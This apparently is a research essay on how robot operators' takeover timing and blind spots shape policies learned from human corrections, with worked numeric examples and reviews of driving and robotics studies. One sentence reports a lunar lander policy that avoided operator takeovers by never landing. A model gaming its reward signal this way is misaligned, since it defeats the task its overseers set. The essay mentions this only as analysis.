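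Atkeson's team built software that also estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings, and stopped the robot when it detected a balance error. The stops prevented several falls in practice and at the contest by giving the remote operator time to rescue the robot, which suggests that operators could fix these problems once they knew about them. The contest took place more than ten years ago, so the number of falls there is weak evidence about current humanoids, but an ordinary camera view still does not show the capture point.

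People without technical knowledge may rely on more general impressions. *Robots in the City* (2026) asked 25 people to judge the safety of robots in streets, and 15 explained what mattered most to them. One person worried about humanoids after watching a YouTube video of one thrashing as it fell. Others mentioned a narrow road or a robot whose purpose was unclear. A video like that might make someone wary of all humanoids without helping them recognise when one is about to fall. But the respondents were not supervising the robots, and trained operators may know better what to look for.

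In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, the novice and intermediate participants who sent the robot into a narrow tunnel apparently did not recognise the difficulty, while experienced participants guided it away from the places where it failed. Everyone could see the tunnel, so the experienced participants probably had a better idea of what the robot could get through, although there were only five of them.

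### What driving films reveal about missed hazards

Research on drivers provides better measurements because novices and experienced drivers can watch the same films. In *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers* (2020), Gharib, Zare-Sadeghi and colleagues showed 35 short clips to 15 men who had held a licence for less than six months and 16 with more than ten years' experience. Participants pressed a button when they saw a hazard that required the driver to respond.

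Novices missed about 14 of the 35 hazards (39.7 per cent), and experienced drivers missed about 4 (11.4 per cent). The researchers had told everyone that each clip probably contained a hazard, so the novices' misses were not due to expecting an uneventful drive. But the experienced drivers were also about 19 years older on average, which may explain some of the difference.

Misses included wrong responses and responses that came after the hazard had left the screen. Novices took 3.58 seconds on average to respond and experienced drivers 1.32 seconds, so novices may have recognised some of the hazards they missed, but too late. Late recognition can affect a robot's dataset in the same way as no recognition, because a takeover that comes after a cup has fallen does not show how to prevent the fall.

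In *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, Sun and Hua (2019) separated noticing a hazard from judging it. They showed 24 clips to 40 novice and 35 experienced drivers. In half of the clips, an object partly or completely hid the hazard at first, such as a bus with a pedestrian behind it. Both groups responded to fewer of these hazards than of the fully visible ones, and novices responded to fewer hazards overall than experienced drivers did.

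Participants then watched each clip again and rated how risky the hazard was. Novices gave lower ratings than experienced drivers, even though they now had time to look, so they may not have responded to some hazards because they considered them minor. Both groups rated the partly hidden hazards as riskier than the visible ones, although they had responded to fewer of the hidden ones. A driver can therefore miss a hazard on the first viewing and still recognise it as dangerous on the second.

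It is less clear whether novices have a higher threshold for calling a situation hazardous or lower sensitivity, meaning they are worse at telling hazardous situations from safe ones. Sun and Hua cite a signal detection study in which untrained novices had a higher threshold. *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?* tested 143 drivers and found that sensitivity differed with experience. The distinction matters for robot operators because asking them to take over sooner lowers their threshold but does not teach them which situations are dangerous.

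### Harm that comes later

If a robot arm leaves a connector slightly loose, the product may pass inspection and fail a week later. The operator sees a completed task and has no reason to take over. RLIF penalises only actions that lead to a takeover, so this run gets no penalty.

Contamination is even harder to recognise because it depends on what the robot did earlier. A gripper that touched raw chicken five minutes ago may look clean when it reaches for the lettuce. An operator who remembers the chicken can take over and wash the gripper, but the dataset then pairs the washing with an image of a clean-looking gripper above lettuce. A policy that uses only the current image can't determine when washing is necessary.

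Some harm builds up while the robot works. At the 2015 contest, some robots' forearm motors overheated and shut down automatically. Atkeson and colleagues now think they could have avoided this by planning for heat as well as movement. If an operator takes over only after the motor stops, they demonstrate how to work with a disabled arm but don't correct the actions that heated the motor.

### Movements the operator cannot foresee

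A robot arm pushing against an object can stand still even though its commanded position is further ahead. If it loses contact, the arm may jump towards that position. *FACTR* (2025) reports this problem in remote control without force feedback. When people used the robot to pivot an object or lift a box with two arms, the arms often lost contact. The gap between the commanded and actual joint positions then produced large torques and abrupt movements that exceeded the robot's speed limits.

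The same could happen while a policy is in control. If the arm's hand is pressing on a drawer and its target position is 4 centimetres behind the drawer front, the hand may jump several centimetres when the drawer moves. A camera image taken just before the jump looks like one of a hand resting lightly on the drawer. Policies that commit to short sequences of actions add to the uncertainty, because they have already chosen the next few movements, which an ordinary video feed does not show.

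Operators can miss a mistake in a robot's plan even when they can see the plan. In the third run of the study by Jiang and colleagues, the robot reached an intersection near the end and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. The display showed the planned route on the map, but only a few participants recognised and corrected the mistake. To spot it, they had to compare the route with where the robot had already been.

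The study does not show what share of attentive people would miss this error. Each run ended when the participant placed a waypoint, so anyone who stepped in earlier never saw the robot choose the wrong tunnel. The error wasted time but endangered nothing, and people might check a planned route more carefully if a mistake could cause an accident.

### Risks that come to seem normal

Operators may recognise a risk at first and gradually stop treating it as one. If an arm carries soup over a keyboard and nothing spills, the operator has a little more reason to think that the route is safe. But a run of successes is weak evidence about rare accidents. If the chance of a spill is 1 per cent per trip, the chance of seeing no spill in 50 trips is

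0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

About three in five operators would therefore see 50 trips without an accident. Even if the chance of a spill were 5 per cent per trip, about 8 per cent of operators would see the same record. An operator who concludes from 50 clean trips that the route is harmless will leave it uncorrected, and every further trip without a spill will seem to confirm that decision.

The nearest evidence comes from drivers. *Cross-cultural effects on drivers' hazard perception* (Lim, 2017) compared drivers in Malaysia with drivers in the United Kingdom, using films from both countries. Malaysian drivers needed more danger before they identified a situation as hazardous. Lim suggests that exposure to more dangerous roads may have desensitised them. In 2010, Malaysia had 24 road deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 3 in the United Kingdom.

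A higher tolerance for danger was probably not the only way Malaysian drivers differed. Lim also asked drivers to predict what would happen next, so that their answers did not depend on how much danger they tolerated. Malaysian drivers predicted hazards less accurately in every experiment that compared the two countries. Seeing more hazards on the road had evidently not made them better at anticipating hazards in the films.

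Lim compared different groups of drivers, so the results cannot show that repeated exposure raised anyone's threshold. To test this in robot operators, researchers would have to show the same people the same risky movement repeatedly and record whether they became slower to take over. The researchers would also have to separate growing acceptance of the risk from fatigue, since either could delay takeovers.

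### When the operator demonstrates the hazard

An operator who cannot recognise a hazard in the robot's behaviour may also create it while in control. For example, an operator who doesn't notice that the robot is wiping too hard might take over to straighten its crooked motion and press too hard as well. The dataset then contains both the robot's uncorrected fault and a demonstration that teaches the robot to repeat it.

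Training can amplify such examples. Sirius gives corrections extra weight, including any in which the operator pressed too hard.

A recording can be flawed even when the robot completes the task. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes novices who complete tasks with a humanoid's joints close to their limits, which leaves the robot less room to adjust its movements. These operators must coordinate many joints with poor viewpoints and weak depth cues. Teams often discover the flawed recordings only when they select training data. To find them sooner, Narayanan and colleagues' software measures how much of the time each command is near its minimum or maximum, which is easier to see in the robot's logs than in video.

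Yan and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations of each simulated task with force feedback and 50 without, then trained a policy on each set. In block lifting, operators succeeded 96 per cent of the time under both conditions, but the policy trained on demonstrations with feedback succeeded in 95 per cent of trials and the other policy in only 60 per cent. Judging the two datasets by the operators' success rate would have missed this difference.

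Yan and colleagues think that operators with feedback may have acted more consistently, which made their demonstrations easier to learn from. Policies trained on those demonstrations succeeded in 53 per cent of stacking trials, compared with 30 per cent for policies trained on demonstrations without feedback. In wiping, the rates were 75 and 65 per cent. If each policy had about 20 trials, as the percentages suggest, the difference in wiping is only two trials. The experiment supports the general point that operators pass on problems they can't feel. However, it used complete demonstrations instead of corrections and measured success instead of damage, so it does not show that a policy learned to press too hard.

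### Why more data from the same set-up does not help

If the robot reaches a hazardous state N times and the operator's takeover probability there is t, the expected number of corrections is

corrections = N × t

Suppose an arm presses too hard on a table 1,000 times. An operator with a takeover probability of 0.4 supplies 400 corrections, while one with a probability of 0.001 supplies one. Collecting ten times as much data from the second operator adds nine corrections and 8,991 uncorrected presses. To get 50 corrections from that operator, the team would have to let the arm press too hard about 50,000 times. If the takeover probability is zero, the team gets no corrections, however much data it collects.

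Even the rare corrections may be of little use. An operator who cannot sense force probably took over for a reason other than excessive force, such as a missed stain, and may press as hard as the robot did. Giving these corrections more weight during training would then teach the policy to clean the stain but not to press more gently.

Some learning methods also assume that an operator who doesn't take over approves of what the robot is doing. Expert Intervention Learning, for example, would count thousands of the wiping arm's hard presses as good enough, so training on more data would reinforce the mistake.

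More data can still reduce the hazard indirectly. If operators keep correcting the arm's position for visible reasons, the policy may learn to approach the table more accurately and so press too hard less often. This reduces N without raising t, so the dataset still lacks examples of what to do when the force is too high. The indirect benefit occurs only if the visible position errors and the invisible excess force share a cause.

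How to raise t depends on why the operator leaves the state alone. A rule against carrying liquids over electronics might be enough for the soup, because the operator can already see the keyboard. But an operator can't tell from the video how hard an arm is pressing, and neither a rule nor a second operator watching the same video would change that. It requires a change to the equipment, such as an added sensor.

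## What happens when several operators' corrections are pooled?

Operators who watch the same video may disagree about whether to take over. This matters for fleet systems such as *SOP* and *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which train one shared policy on corrections from several robots. Cautious operators supply most of the corrections for mild states, and operators who let the robot reach the worst states supply most of the corrections for those, so an operator's influence on the pooled dataset is not proportional to the hours they work.

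### Who corrects the worst states?

Suppose several operators watch robots that run the same policy and drift in the same ways. Operator i supervises a share w_i of the drifts and has a takeover probability of t_ik at danger level k. As before, r_k is the share of runs that would reach level k if nobody took over. The share of operator i's drifts that get as far as level k is

R_ik = r_k × (1 − t_i1) × (1 − t_i2) × … × (1 − t_i,k−1)

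Across all operators, the share of drifts in which a correction starts at level k is

s_k = Σ w_i × R_ik × t_ik

and the pooled takeover rate, meaning the share of drifts reaching level k in which someone takes over there, is

T_k = s_k / Σ (w_i × R_ik)

An operator's weight at level k is therefore w_i × R_ik. Someone who usually takes over early has little weight at the dangerous levels, because few of their drifts reach those levels.

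The table applies this to 1,000 drifts shared between the cautious and tolerant operators from the four-level example.

| Danger level | Takeovers if the cautious operator supervises 90% | Share from the tolerant operator | Takeovers if each supervises half | Share from the tolerant operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 1% | 110 | 9% |
| 2 | 442 | 2% | 289 | 17% |
| 3 | 294 | 12% | 320 | 55% |
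| 4 | 70 | 61% | 227 | 93% |
| Failures | 12 | 88% | 54 | 99% |

The tolerant operator supplies 61 per cent of the level-4 corrections with only a tenth of the drifts. The policy therefore learns what to do in the worst states mostly from the less cautious operator.

Averaging the operators' takeover probabilities gives the wrong pooled rate. At level 3, the cautious operator's probability is 0.9 and the tolerant operator's is 0.4, for an average of 0.65. But if each operator has 500 drifts, only 160 of the cautious operator's reach level 3, compared with 441 of the tolerant operator's. The operators take over in 320 of these 601 drifts, so the pooled rate is 0.53.

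If a team replaced both operators with one simulated operator who had their average probabilities at every level, it would expect 25 failures in 1,000 drifts, but the real pair would allow 54.

The tolerant operator's reason for waiting determines whether it is bad for that person to teach the robot how to handle the worst states. In the tunnel study, experienced participants stepped in later than novices, and their help achieved more. But an operator may also step in late because their attention lapsed, and then the correction comes from someone who has only just noticed the problem.

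Suppose 95 per cent of the cautious operator's corrections are good examples and 70 per cent of the tolerant operator's are. If the cautious operator supervises 90 per cent of drifts, about 95 per cent of the pooled level-1 corrections are good, but only 80 per cent of those at level 4. A team that checked a random sample would mostly see good corrections from mild states.

### Conflicting actions to imitate

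Operators also differ in what they do after taking over. Suppose a bottle stands between the cup and the middle of the table. The cautious operator always steers five centimetres to the left of it and the tolerant operator five centimetres to the right. If a policy outputs a single action and training minimises the squared error, the policy learns the average of the recorded actions. With q_ik as the share of level-k corrections that come from operator i, and a_i as that operator's action, the average is

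a_k = Σ q_ik × a_i

If the operators have equal shares of the drifts and only the states where corrections start are counted, the policy would steer 3.3 centimetres to the left at level 2 and 4.3 centimetres to the right at level 4. At level 3, where the operators supply similar numbers of corrections, it would steer half a centimetre to the right and into the bottle, which neither operator ever did.

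Many current policies can represent several options and choose one. Even the older Sirius used a network that outputs a mixture of bell curves, which can put one peak on each side of the bottle. Such a policy avoids averaging the two sides, but it may start to the left and then switch to the right at the next step. Committing to short sequences of actions makes switching less frequent.

Teegavarapu and colleagues warn that strictly imitating corrections can teach a policy several competing ways of doing a task, even when all the corrections come from one operator. When several operators' corrections are pooled, they can also differ from one operator to another.

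*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), a study of people controlling robot hands remotely, argues that demonstrations have to be consistent relative to what the policy observes. An operator who responds consistently to a cue that the policy lacks can still produce data that seems inconsistent. Pooling could make this worse if operators use different displays. For example, an operator with force feedback may loosen the robot's grip on a cup, while another who sees only video keeps the grip unchanged. The training data would then contain two different actions for the same image.

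### Which of the robot's actions were bad?

Methods that down-weight the robot's behaviour before a takeover require an estimate of when the trouble began. Liu and colleagues discard the 15 actions before a takeover, which suits an operator who reacts in about two seconds. If the operator reacts in one second, seven or eight of those actions may have been fine, and if the operator takes longer than two seconds, some bad actions stay in the dataset.

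Different thresholds can cause a larger error than different reaction times. Suppose the cup takes two seconds to move from one danger level to the next, so the window covers exactly one move, and operators take over as soon as the cup reaches their threshold. When the cautious operator takes over at level 2, the window removes the move from level 1 to level 2. When the tolerant operator takes over at level 4, the window removes only the move from level 3 to level 4, and the two earlier moves towards the edge stay in the dataset as ordinary robot behaviour.

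If the cautious operator supervises everything, the cup moves from level 1 to level 2 in 800 of 1,000 drifts, and 320 of these moves stay in the dataset. If each operator supervises half, the cup makes the move 890 times, and 601 of these moves stay in the dataset. The share of moves that the policy may copy rises from 40 to 68 per cent, although the robot has not changed. Sirius reduces the effect by giving corrections half of the total training weight, but the remaining robot data still contain more examples of drifting outwards.

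A longer window doesn't solve this. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* tested Expert Intervention Learning on delayed takeovers with windows of 5 and 30 steps. Treating every step in the 30-step window as bad worked poorly, and so did treating every step outside the window as good. The paper concludes that the stretch before a late takeover contains both good and bad actions, and it settles on a version of the method that counts only steps taken more than 30 steps before a takeover as good.

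In a simulated motorway task, even this version did much worse than HG-DAgger, which ignores when the mistakes happened. The car travelled an average of 130 units, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger, and it crashed or left the road in every run, compared with 85 per cent. On a simulated roundabout, however, it crashed or left the road in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for HG-DAgger. Misreading the timing of takeovers can therefore be worse than ignoring it, but the result depends on the task. These experiments varied delay without comparing operators, so they show only what happens when one rule has to fit both prompt and late takeovers.

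### Penalties that depend on the staff rota

Disagreement between operators does little harm to methods that penalise takeovers, such as RLIF, if the robot's behaviour always gets worse. In the four-level example, the cautious operator takes over in 998 of 1,000 drifts and the tolerant one in 894, so both teach the policy that drifting is bad.

The disagreement matters more when the robot does something risky that usually ends well. Suppose the arm can carry the cup along a short route near the table's edge or along a longer one through some clutter. On the short route, the cautious operator takes over in 60 per cent of trips and the tolerant operator in 10 per cent. On the long route, both take over in 30 per cent. If the tolerant operator supervises a share w of the trips on each route, and each trip has at most one takeover, with a penalty of −1, then

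average reward on the short route = −(0.6 − 0.5w)

average reward on the long route = −0.3

The policy learns to prefer the short route along the edge if w, the share of trips the tolerant operator supervises, is above 0.6. It will avoid that route if the tolerant operator supervises half the trips, but prefer it if they supervise 70 per cent. A change in the rota can therefore reverse what the policy learns, even if neither operator's judgment of risk changes.

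Some comparisons between operators remain valid. As *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* points out, behaviour that makes a tolerant operator take over must have been worse than behaviour that an equally or less tolerant operator left alone. But if a cautious operator took over in one run and a tolerant operator left another alone, we can't tell which was worse. Making these comparisons requires a record of how tolerant the operator was at each takeover. It also assumes that operators agree on which behaviour is worse and differ only in how bad it must be before they take over.

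### When operators differ by site, shift or robot

So far we have assumed that both operators supervise the same kinds of drift. In practice, one may work in Berlin and the other in Osaka, or one during the day and the other at night. The effect of the operator's judgment then can't be separated in the data from the effects of everything else that differs between the two places or shifts.

Suppose the cautious operator works by day and the tolerant one by night, and each supervises 500 drifts. The dataset then contains 15 level-4 corrections in daylight and 212 under artificial light. The difference in lighting is visible in the policy's camera images. If the dataset also includes the robot's uncorrected actions, the policy may learn to turn back early by day and late at night, although the danger is the same. The policy also has hardly any daylight examples of a severe rescue to learn from.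 This gap is easy to miss because the total of 227 level-4 corrections looks adequate.

Confounding also makes it hard to tell which operators are cautious, because robots of the same model can perform very differently. In the 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. Nobody was taking over at that stage, so the operators' thresholds cannot explain the difference. If one operator had supervised robots 3 and 4 and another had supervised robots 6 and 7, the second would probably have looked more cautious.

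Assigning staff sensibly can make the problem worse. If a team gives its most difficult robots to its best operator, that person's corrections will come from worse states and succeed less often than everyone else's. An analyst who didn't know about the assignment could mistake the best operator for the worst.

### What happened when a robot fleet pooled its corrections

The clearest numbers on pooling come from the first, human-gated stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, where the largest single run pooled corrections from 16 robots. For the three hardest tasks, the researchers also trained a policy on a mixture of data from runs with different numbers of robots. The project is best known for a later stage that trained with 96 robots, but that stage used no new corrections.

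The table gives the success rate of each policy over 120 trials, on two robots that had not supplied any training data.

| Task | Demonstrations only | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots | Mixture of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 36% | 86% | 91% | 98% | – | – |
| Folding clothes | 65% | 77% | 81% | 86% | – | – |
| Phone charging | 16% | 1% | 59% | 59% | – | 60% |
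| Stool assembly | 63% | 2% | 80% | 80% | 63% | 82% |
| Phone packaging | 2% | 2% | 33% | 65% | 68% | 79% |

After training with corrections from a single robot, the policy was far worse at charging phones and assembling stools than after training on demonstrations alone. The researchers suggest that the policy may have adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and its operator's behaviour. Pooling corrections from four robots removed the problem.

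The table can't separate the effect of having several operators from the effects of having more data and more robots, so it is weaker evidence for pooling operators than it looks. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so four robots supplied about four times as much data as one. The policy also saw four robots' cameras and workspaces, which should help on a robot it has never seen. A policy trained on data from four robots supervised by one person might have done just as well.

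The fall in stool assembly success from 80 to 63 per cent with 16 robots is too large to be explained by chance in the 120 test trials. It could still reflect chance in training, since the paper reports only one policy for each number of robots. The researchers suggest that the fall may be due to people's limited capacity to monitor and correct so many robots, along with changes in the data. If they are right, adding robots changed which data the operators selected as well as how much was collected. The mixture of data from different runs did slightly better than any single run, so combining their corrections at least did not reduce performance.

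### How cleaning rules change each operator's share

The pooled datasets held between 148 and 978 successful runs per task, and people controlled the robots in 40 to 75 per cent of the recorded frames. The system did not train on all of these frames. It applied four rules, and each can change how much an operator contributes:

- It kept only runs that ended in success.
- It trained on sequences of 30 actions, about one second of movement, and only if a person had performed every action in the sequence.
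- It discarded the first few possible starting points in each correction, when operators tend to hesitate or move abruptly.
- During training, it ignored examples that the policy predicted unusually badly.

The rule about complete sequences favours operators who keep control for longer. A correction of n frames in the middle of a run contains n − 29 complete sequences. If the system also discards, say, the first 15 starting points, a two-second correction supplies 16 training examples and a four-second correction supplies 76. A correction of less than a second supplies none, unless the run ends before the robot regains control. Two operators with the same threshold and the same number of takeovers can therefore have very different influence on the policy.

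The last rule may remove a disproportionate share of unusual operators' corrections. The researchers added it after finding that about 5 to 10 per cent of examples in a training batch had very high errors. They acknowledge that a large error does not prove that the person acted wrongly. The state may have been rare, or one operator may have handled it differently from the others. If the cautious operator supervises 90 per cent of drifts, level-4 corrections make up 7 per cent of all corrections, and most come from the operator who supervises the other 10 per cent. The policy would predict these corrections badly because they are rare and differ from what the cautious operator does. The paper doesn't report whose corrections the filter removed, so this is a risk to check for.

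### Differences in skill

Operators differ in when they take over a robot and in how well they control it. Narayanan and colleagues report that novices gave inconsistent demonstrations in RoboTurk, an early project that crowdsourced demonstrations from remote operators. BridgeData V2, a collection of more than 60,000 recordings, still contains poor ones.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, six people each performed every task 20 times by remote control. Their success rates in phone packaging ranged from 25 to 95 per cent. The person with the 25 per cent rate succeeded in all 20 attempts at flower arranging. Another succeeded in 95 per cent of phone packaging attempts but only 60 per cent at flower arranging, the lowest score of the six. A team that gave more weight to operators with higher overall skill would therefore misjudge some of them on some tasks. Each person performed the whole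 task, so these results don't show who would have taken over early.

*ROVE*, from the robot maker XPENG, shows what can happen when corrections are poor. Its operators control a humanoid with their whole bodies and both hands, and first have to match the robot's pose. Even skilled operators often hesitate, pull the hands back or spend time adapting before they make progress. When the researchers trained a policy with HG-DAgger, which copies all of this, the policy often hesitated too. It did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations, both at wiping a whiteboard and in a task with a toaster.

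The same project tested where to place the penalty for a failure. In the whiteboard task, the policy succeeded in 65 per cent of trials when the penalty came after the operator had adapted, and in 50 per cent when it came at the moment of takeover. With 20 marks to wipe in each test, that is a difference of three trials, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's table lists a drop of 30 percentage points, but that drop is measured from the 80 per cent achieved by a policy that also differed in another setting. It makes sense that the earlier penalty would lower the success rate, because it leaves the operator's hesitation among the actions that count as recovery.

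### Separating skill from timing

An operator's share of control time depends on skill and timing. If two people each take over once per run, and one needs eight seconds for a correction that takes the other four, the slower person controls the robot for twice as long without being any more cautious.

*I3L* reports a study in which three operators with different amounts of experience each supervised a robot that hung up mugs, for 25 runs in each of three rounds. They controlled the robot for 16.1, 34.6 and 16.4 per cent of the time in the first round, and for 11.8, 19.9 and 14.7 per cent over all three rounds. If their runs were equally long, the second operator would supply 52 per cent of the human actions in the pooled data from the first round and 43 per cent over all three, from only a third of the runs. That operator may have taken over sooner or corrected more slowly. The three also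 appear to have trained separate policies, so the second operator may have had a worse one to supervise. The study was designed to show that all three could reduce their workload, and it supports that conclusion.

Researchers who study several people, including Teegavarapu and colleagues, often train on each person's corrections separately. This works well for comparing methods across people, but it can't show what happens when their corrections disagree within one dataset.

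The humanoid comparison in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* comes closest to isolating the effect of timing, because one program supplied all the corrections, which kept skill constant. The policy trained on high delays earned less reward than the one trained on low delays, and its termination score was about three times as high (6.69 against 2.14). This suggests that replacing a prompt operator's corrections with a late operator's would lower performance. However, each dataset was built around one average delay, so the experiment did not test whether deliberately mixing prompt and late corrections has advantages.

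In *ROVE*, one person watches the humanoid and decides when to stop it, and another performs the correction. This division suggests a way to separate the effects of timing and skill in experiments with people. Researchers could pair each of several supervisors with each of several operators and train a policy on each pair's corrections. Differences between supervisors would then reflect timing, and differences between operators would reflect skill. The comparison would need care because a supervisor who stops the robot late gives every operator a harder state to recover from.

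### Do varied thresholds widen coverage?

The main argument for pooling is that people with different thresholds correct different states. A cautious operator shows the policy how to turn back early, and a tolerant one shows it how to recover when it is close to failure. For the four-level example, the next table shows how many drifts a team would need to collect 50 level-4 corrections and how many failures it should expect in the process. The "intermediate" operator's takeover probability at each level is the average of the two operators' probabilities.

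| Who supervises | Drifts needed | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious operator only | 1,645 | 2.6 |
| Cautious 90%, tolerant 10% | 717 | 8.6 |
| Cautious 50%, tolerant 50% | 220 | 11.8 |
| Tolerant operator only | 118 | 12.5 |
| One intermediate operator | 282 | 7.1 |

Giving a tenth of the drifts to the tolerant operator more than halves the number of drifts needed. This helps when the policy improves between rounds. If the number of drifts halves each round, as in the earlier example, the 90–10 pair's total approaches 139 level-4 corrections instead of 61.

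The cautious operator has the fewest failures per level-4 correction, because they almost always take over when the cup reaches level 4. A team with plenty of time and expensive cups might reasonably prefer to wait.

The intermediate operator needs fewer drifts than the 90–10 pair and allows fewer failures, which weakens the argument for mixing thresholds. In this example, a team would do better to persuade its operators to wait a little longer than to add a very tolerant colleague. The takeover probabilities are invented, so real ones could change the ranking, but a wider spread of thresholds is not automatically better than a well-chosen threshold that everyone shares.

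The case for pooling is stronger when operators recognise different hazards. Suppose one operator takes over in half of the runs where soup passes over a keyboard but never notices a slightly loose connector. Another takes over for half of the loose connectors but doesn't consider the soup a hazard. If each hazard occurs 100 times, either operator alone would supply 50 corrections for one hazard and none for the other. If they share the work equally, the dataset gets about 25 corrections for each. Lowering either operator's threshold for taking over would not produce corrections for both hazards.

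The pooled dataset would also contain about 75 uncorrected runs for each hazard, including 50 supervised by the operator who saw nothing wrong. A method that treats the lack of a correction as approval would count all of these runs as evidence against the 25 corrections.

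## What blind spots does the trained policy inherit?

An operator who is watching can make up for some gaps in a policy's training by taking over again, but nobody does this once the policy works alone. The policy might then drop a cup because it never learned to bring one back from the edge, or carry soup over a keyboard because no operator ever objected. It might also make a long detour around a harmless napkin because an operator used to take over there. An ordinary success rate can be high despite all of these problems, and each needs a different test.

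### Recovery that the policy never learned

In the four-level example, the cautious operator started only 30 corrections at level 4, the most dangerous level. To find out whether the policy can recover from level 4, a team has to put the cup there and let the policy continue. If the team tests only ordinary trips, the cup may reach level 4 too rarely to show a problem.

Two recent benchmarks run this kind of test in simulation. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed a policy's actions up to the point where it had gone wrong, then let each policy under test continue the task. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, one policy succeeded in 98.8 per cent of ordinary trials but only 48 per cent of trials from these disturbed states. Another succeeded in 94.2 per cent of ordinary trials and 64.4 per cent of disturbed ones, so a team choosing by ordinary success would pick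 the policy that recovers less often.

The recovery rates don't predict how often a robot would recover in daily use, because the researchers kept only states from which four reference policies together succeeded in 10 to 90 per cent of attempts.

On a second set of tasks, policies recovered in only 15 to 20 per cent of trials from states that had led to their own failures, while other policies recovered from the same states in 58 to 70 per cent. Part of this gap comes from how the states were chosen, since the benchmark included a state only if the policy that reached it then failed. But the other policies' results show that recovery was possible, so a team should include the states its own policy gets into.

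The states a test designer chooses may be easier to recover from than the ones a robot actually reaches. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains separate recovery policies for simulated robots, warns that its tests use states the designer sampled. The robot might end up face down, a position the tests leave out.

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,178 failures that policies had produced by themselves and sorted them by what recovery required. When the robot only had to retry an action, success rates ranged from 7 to 57 per cent, depending on the policy and the tasks. When it first had to clear away an obstruction it had caused, no policy's success rate exceeded 12.4 per cent.

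The researchers then had four people record 3,184 recoveries and added them to the training data of two policies. Recovery improved in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.1 to 7.3 percentage points. Adding the missing kind of data therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy learns to recover.

Researchers can run similar tests on real robots. *EgoRecovery* (2026) starts some trials just after a failed attempt to insert a brush into a tube. The starting positions vary, but the training data include the same kinds of failure, so success does not show that the policy can handle a new kind. In *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026), a real arm succeeded in 20 to 25 per cent of trials with moved objects and unusual starting positions. The 25 per cent figure is approximate, since a quarter of the 50 reported trials is not a whole number.

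None of these experiments compares policies trained by cautious operators with policies trained by tolerant ones. They show that policies can be good at a task and poor at recovery, but not how much of the poor recovery comes from early takeovers. To measure that, researchers could train one policy on a cautious operator's corrections and another on a tolerant operator's, then start both policies at every danger level.

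### Habits that nobody corrected

An arm that wipes tables too hard does so during ordinary work, so starting the policy close to failure would not reveal the problem. The success rate would not reveal it either, because the table still gets clean. If the same operators watch the trained policy through the same cameras, they will probably miss the problem again.

The team needs something the operators did not have, such as a force sensor under the table or, for the soup, a list of hazards to check the video against.

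Looking for risky behaviour is much quicker than waiting for an accident. If a robot arm carries soup over a keyboard on every trip and spills it on 1 per cent of them, a team could spot the risky route on the first trip but would need about 300 trips to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one spill.

### Caution copied from needless takeovers

Unnecessary takeovers also affect what the policy learns. If an operator takes over 50 times to move the cup away from a harmless napkin, the policy may learn to avoid napkins. It will still deliver the cup, but more slowly, and it may fail when the cup has to go on the napkin. In the lunar lander experiment by Pronovost and colleagues, the policy avoided takeovers by never landing.

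To test for excessive caution, a team can give the policy situations that look alarming but are known to be safe, and record its detours, pauses and unfinished tasks. It can also replay takeovers in a simulator without the operator stepping in. If 30 of 100 replays end in failure, about 70 of the takeovers were needless.

Caution can also be useful. When Kelly and colleagues tested policies on a real car, the one trained with HG-DAgger stayed further from the road's edge than the one trained with DAgger. The recorded paths can't show whether the extra distance was excessive. A detour that adds two seconds may be worthwhile if it prevents enough accidents.

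There is less direct evidence that policies copy operators' caution than that they recover poorly. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that in some uncertain states, letting the robot explore within safety limits often worked better than frequent human guidance. This suggests that needless takeovers can slow learning, but it does not show that the finished policies were too cautious.

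### HG-DAgger's learned safety threshold

A policy that works alone would be safer if it could recognise when it needs help. Kelly and colleagues tried to learn a warning level for this from the operator's takeovers. Their policy is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each propose a steering angle and a speed. They use the disagreement between the networks as a measure of risk, which they call doubt. If v_steer and v_speed are the variances of the proposals, then

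d = √(v_steer² + v_speed²)

Each time the operator takes over, the software logs the doubt value d. After training, the threshold τ is the average of the last quarter of these values, so with 40 takeovers it averages the last ten. The estimated permitted set contains every state where d is at most τ. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a future system could hand control to a more conservative controller when d exceeds τ.

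In the earlier comparison of simulated starts, cars that started inside the estimated set collided one-twelfth as often and left the road one-twentieth as often as cars that started outside it. When they did leave the road, they stayed off for 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 3.7 seconds for cars that started outside. But the starting positions extended up to 6 metres either side of the middle of the road, which was apparently only 6 metres wide, so some of the cars that started outside the set may already have been off the road.

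Using a policy trained on a real car, the researchers also tested whether the threshold could separate clear road from obstacles and off-road areas. In 40 random layouts, it did so almost as well as the best possible threshold. A slightly higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and a lower one marked safe areas as dangerous.

The driving test used a real car with a simulated road and obstacles. The policy trained with behavioural cloning collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's policy collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The reported rates imply that the first two policies drove about one kilometre each. If HG-DAgger's policy drove as far, its true collision rate could still be as high as three per kilometre, at 95 per cent confidence. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for more tests. The test also compared the policies'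 driving without using the threshold to hand over control.

### Whose judgment does the threshold contain?

The threshold depends on when the operator took over. Suppose doubt is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 at the four danger levels, and both operators from the earlier example supervise the same policy. If the last quarter of the log has the same mix of takeovers as the whole log, the thresholds are as follows.

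| Operator | Average doubt at takeover (τ) | Levels that count as safe | Share of takeovers that started at those levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.26 | 1 and 2 | 68% |
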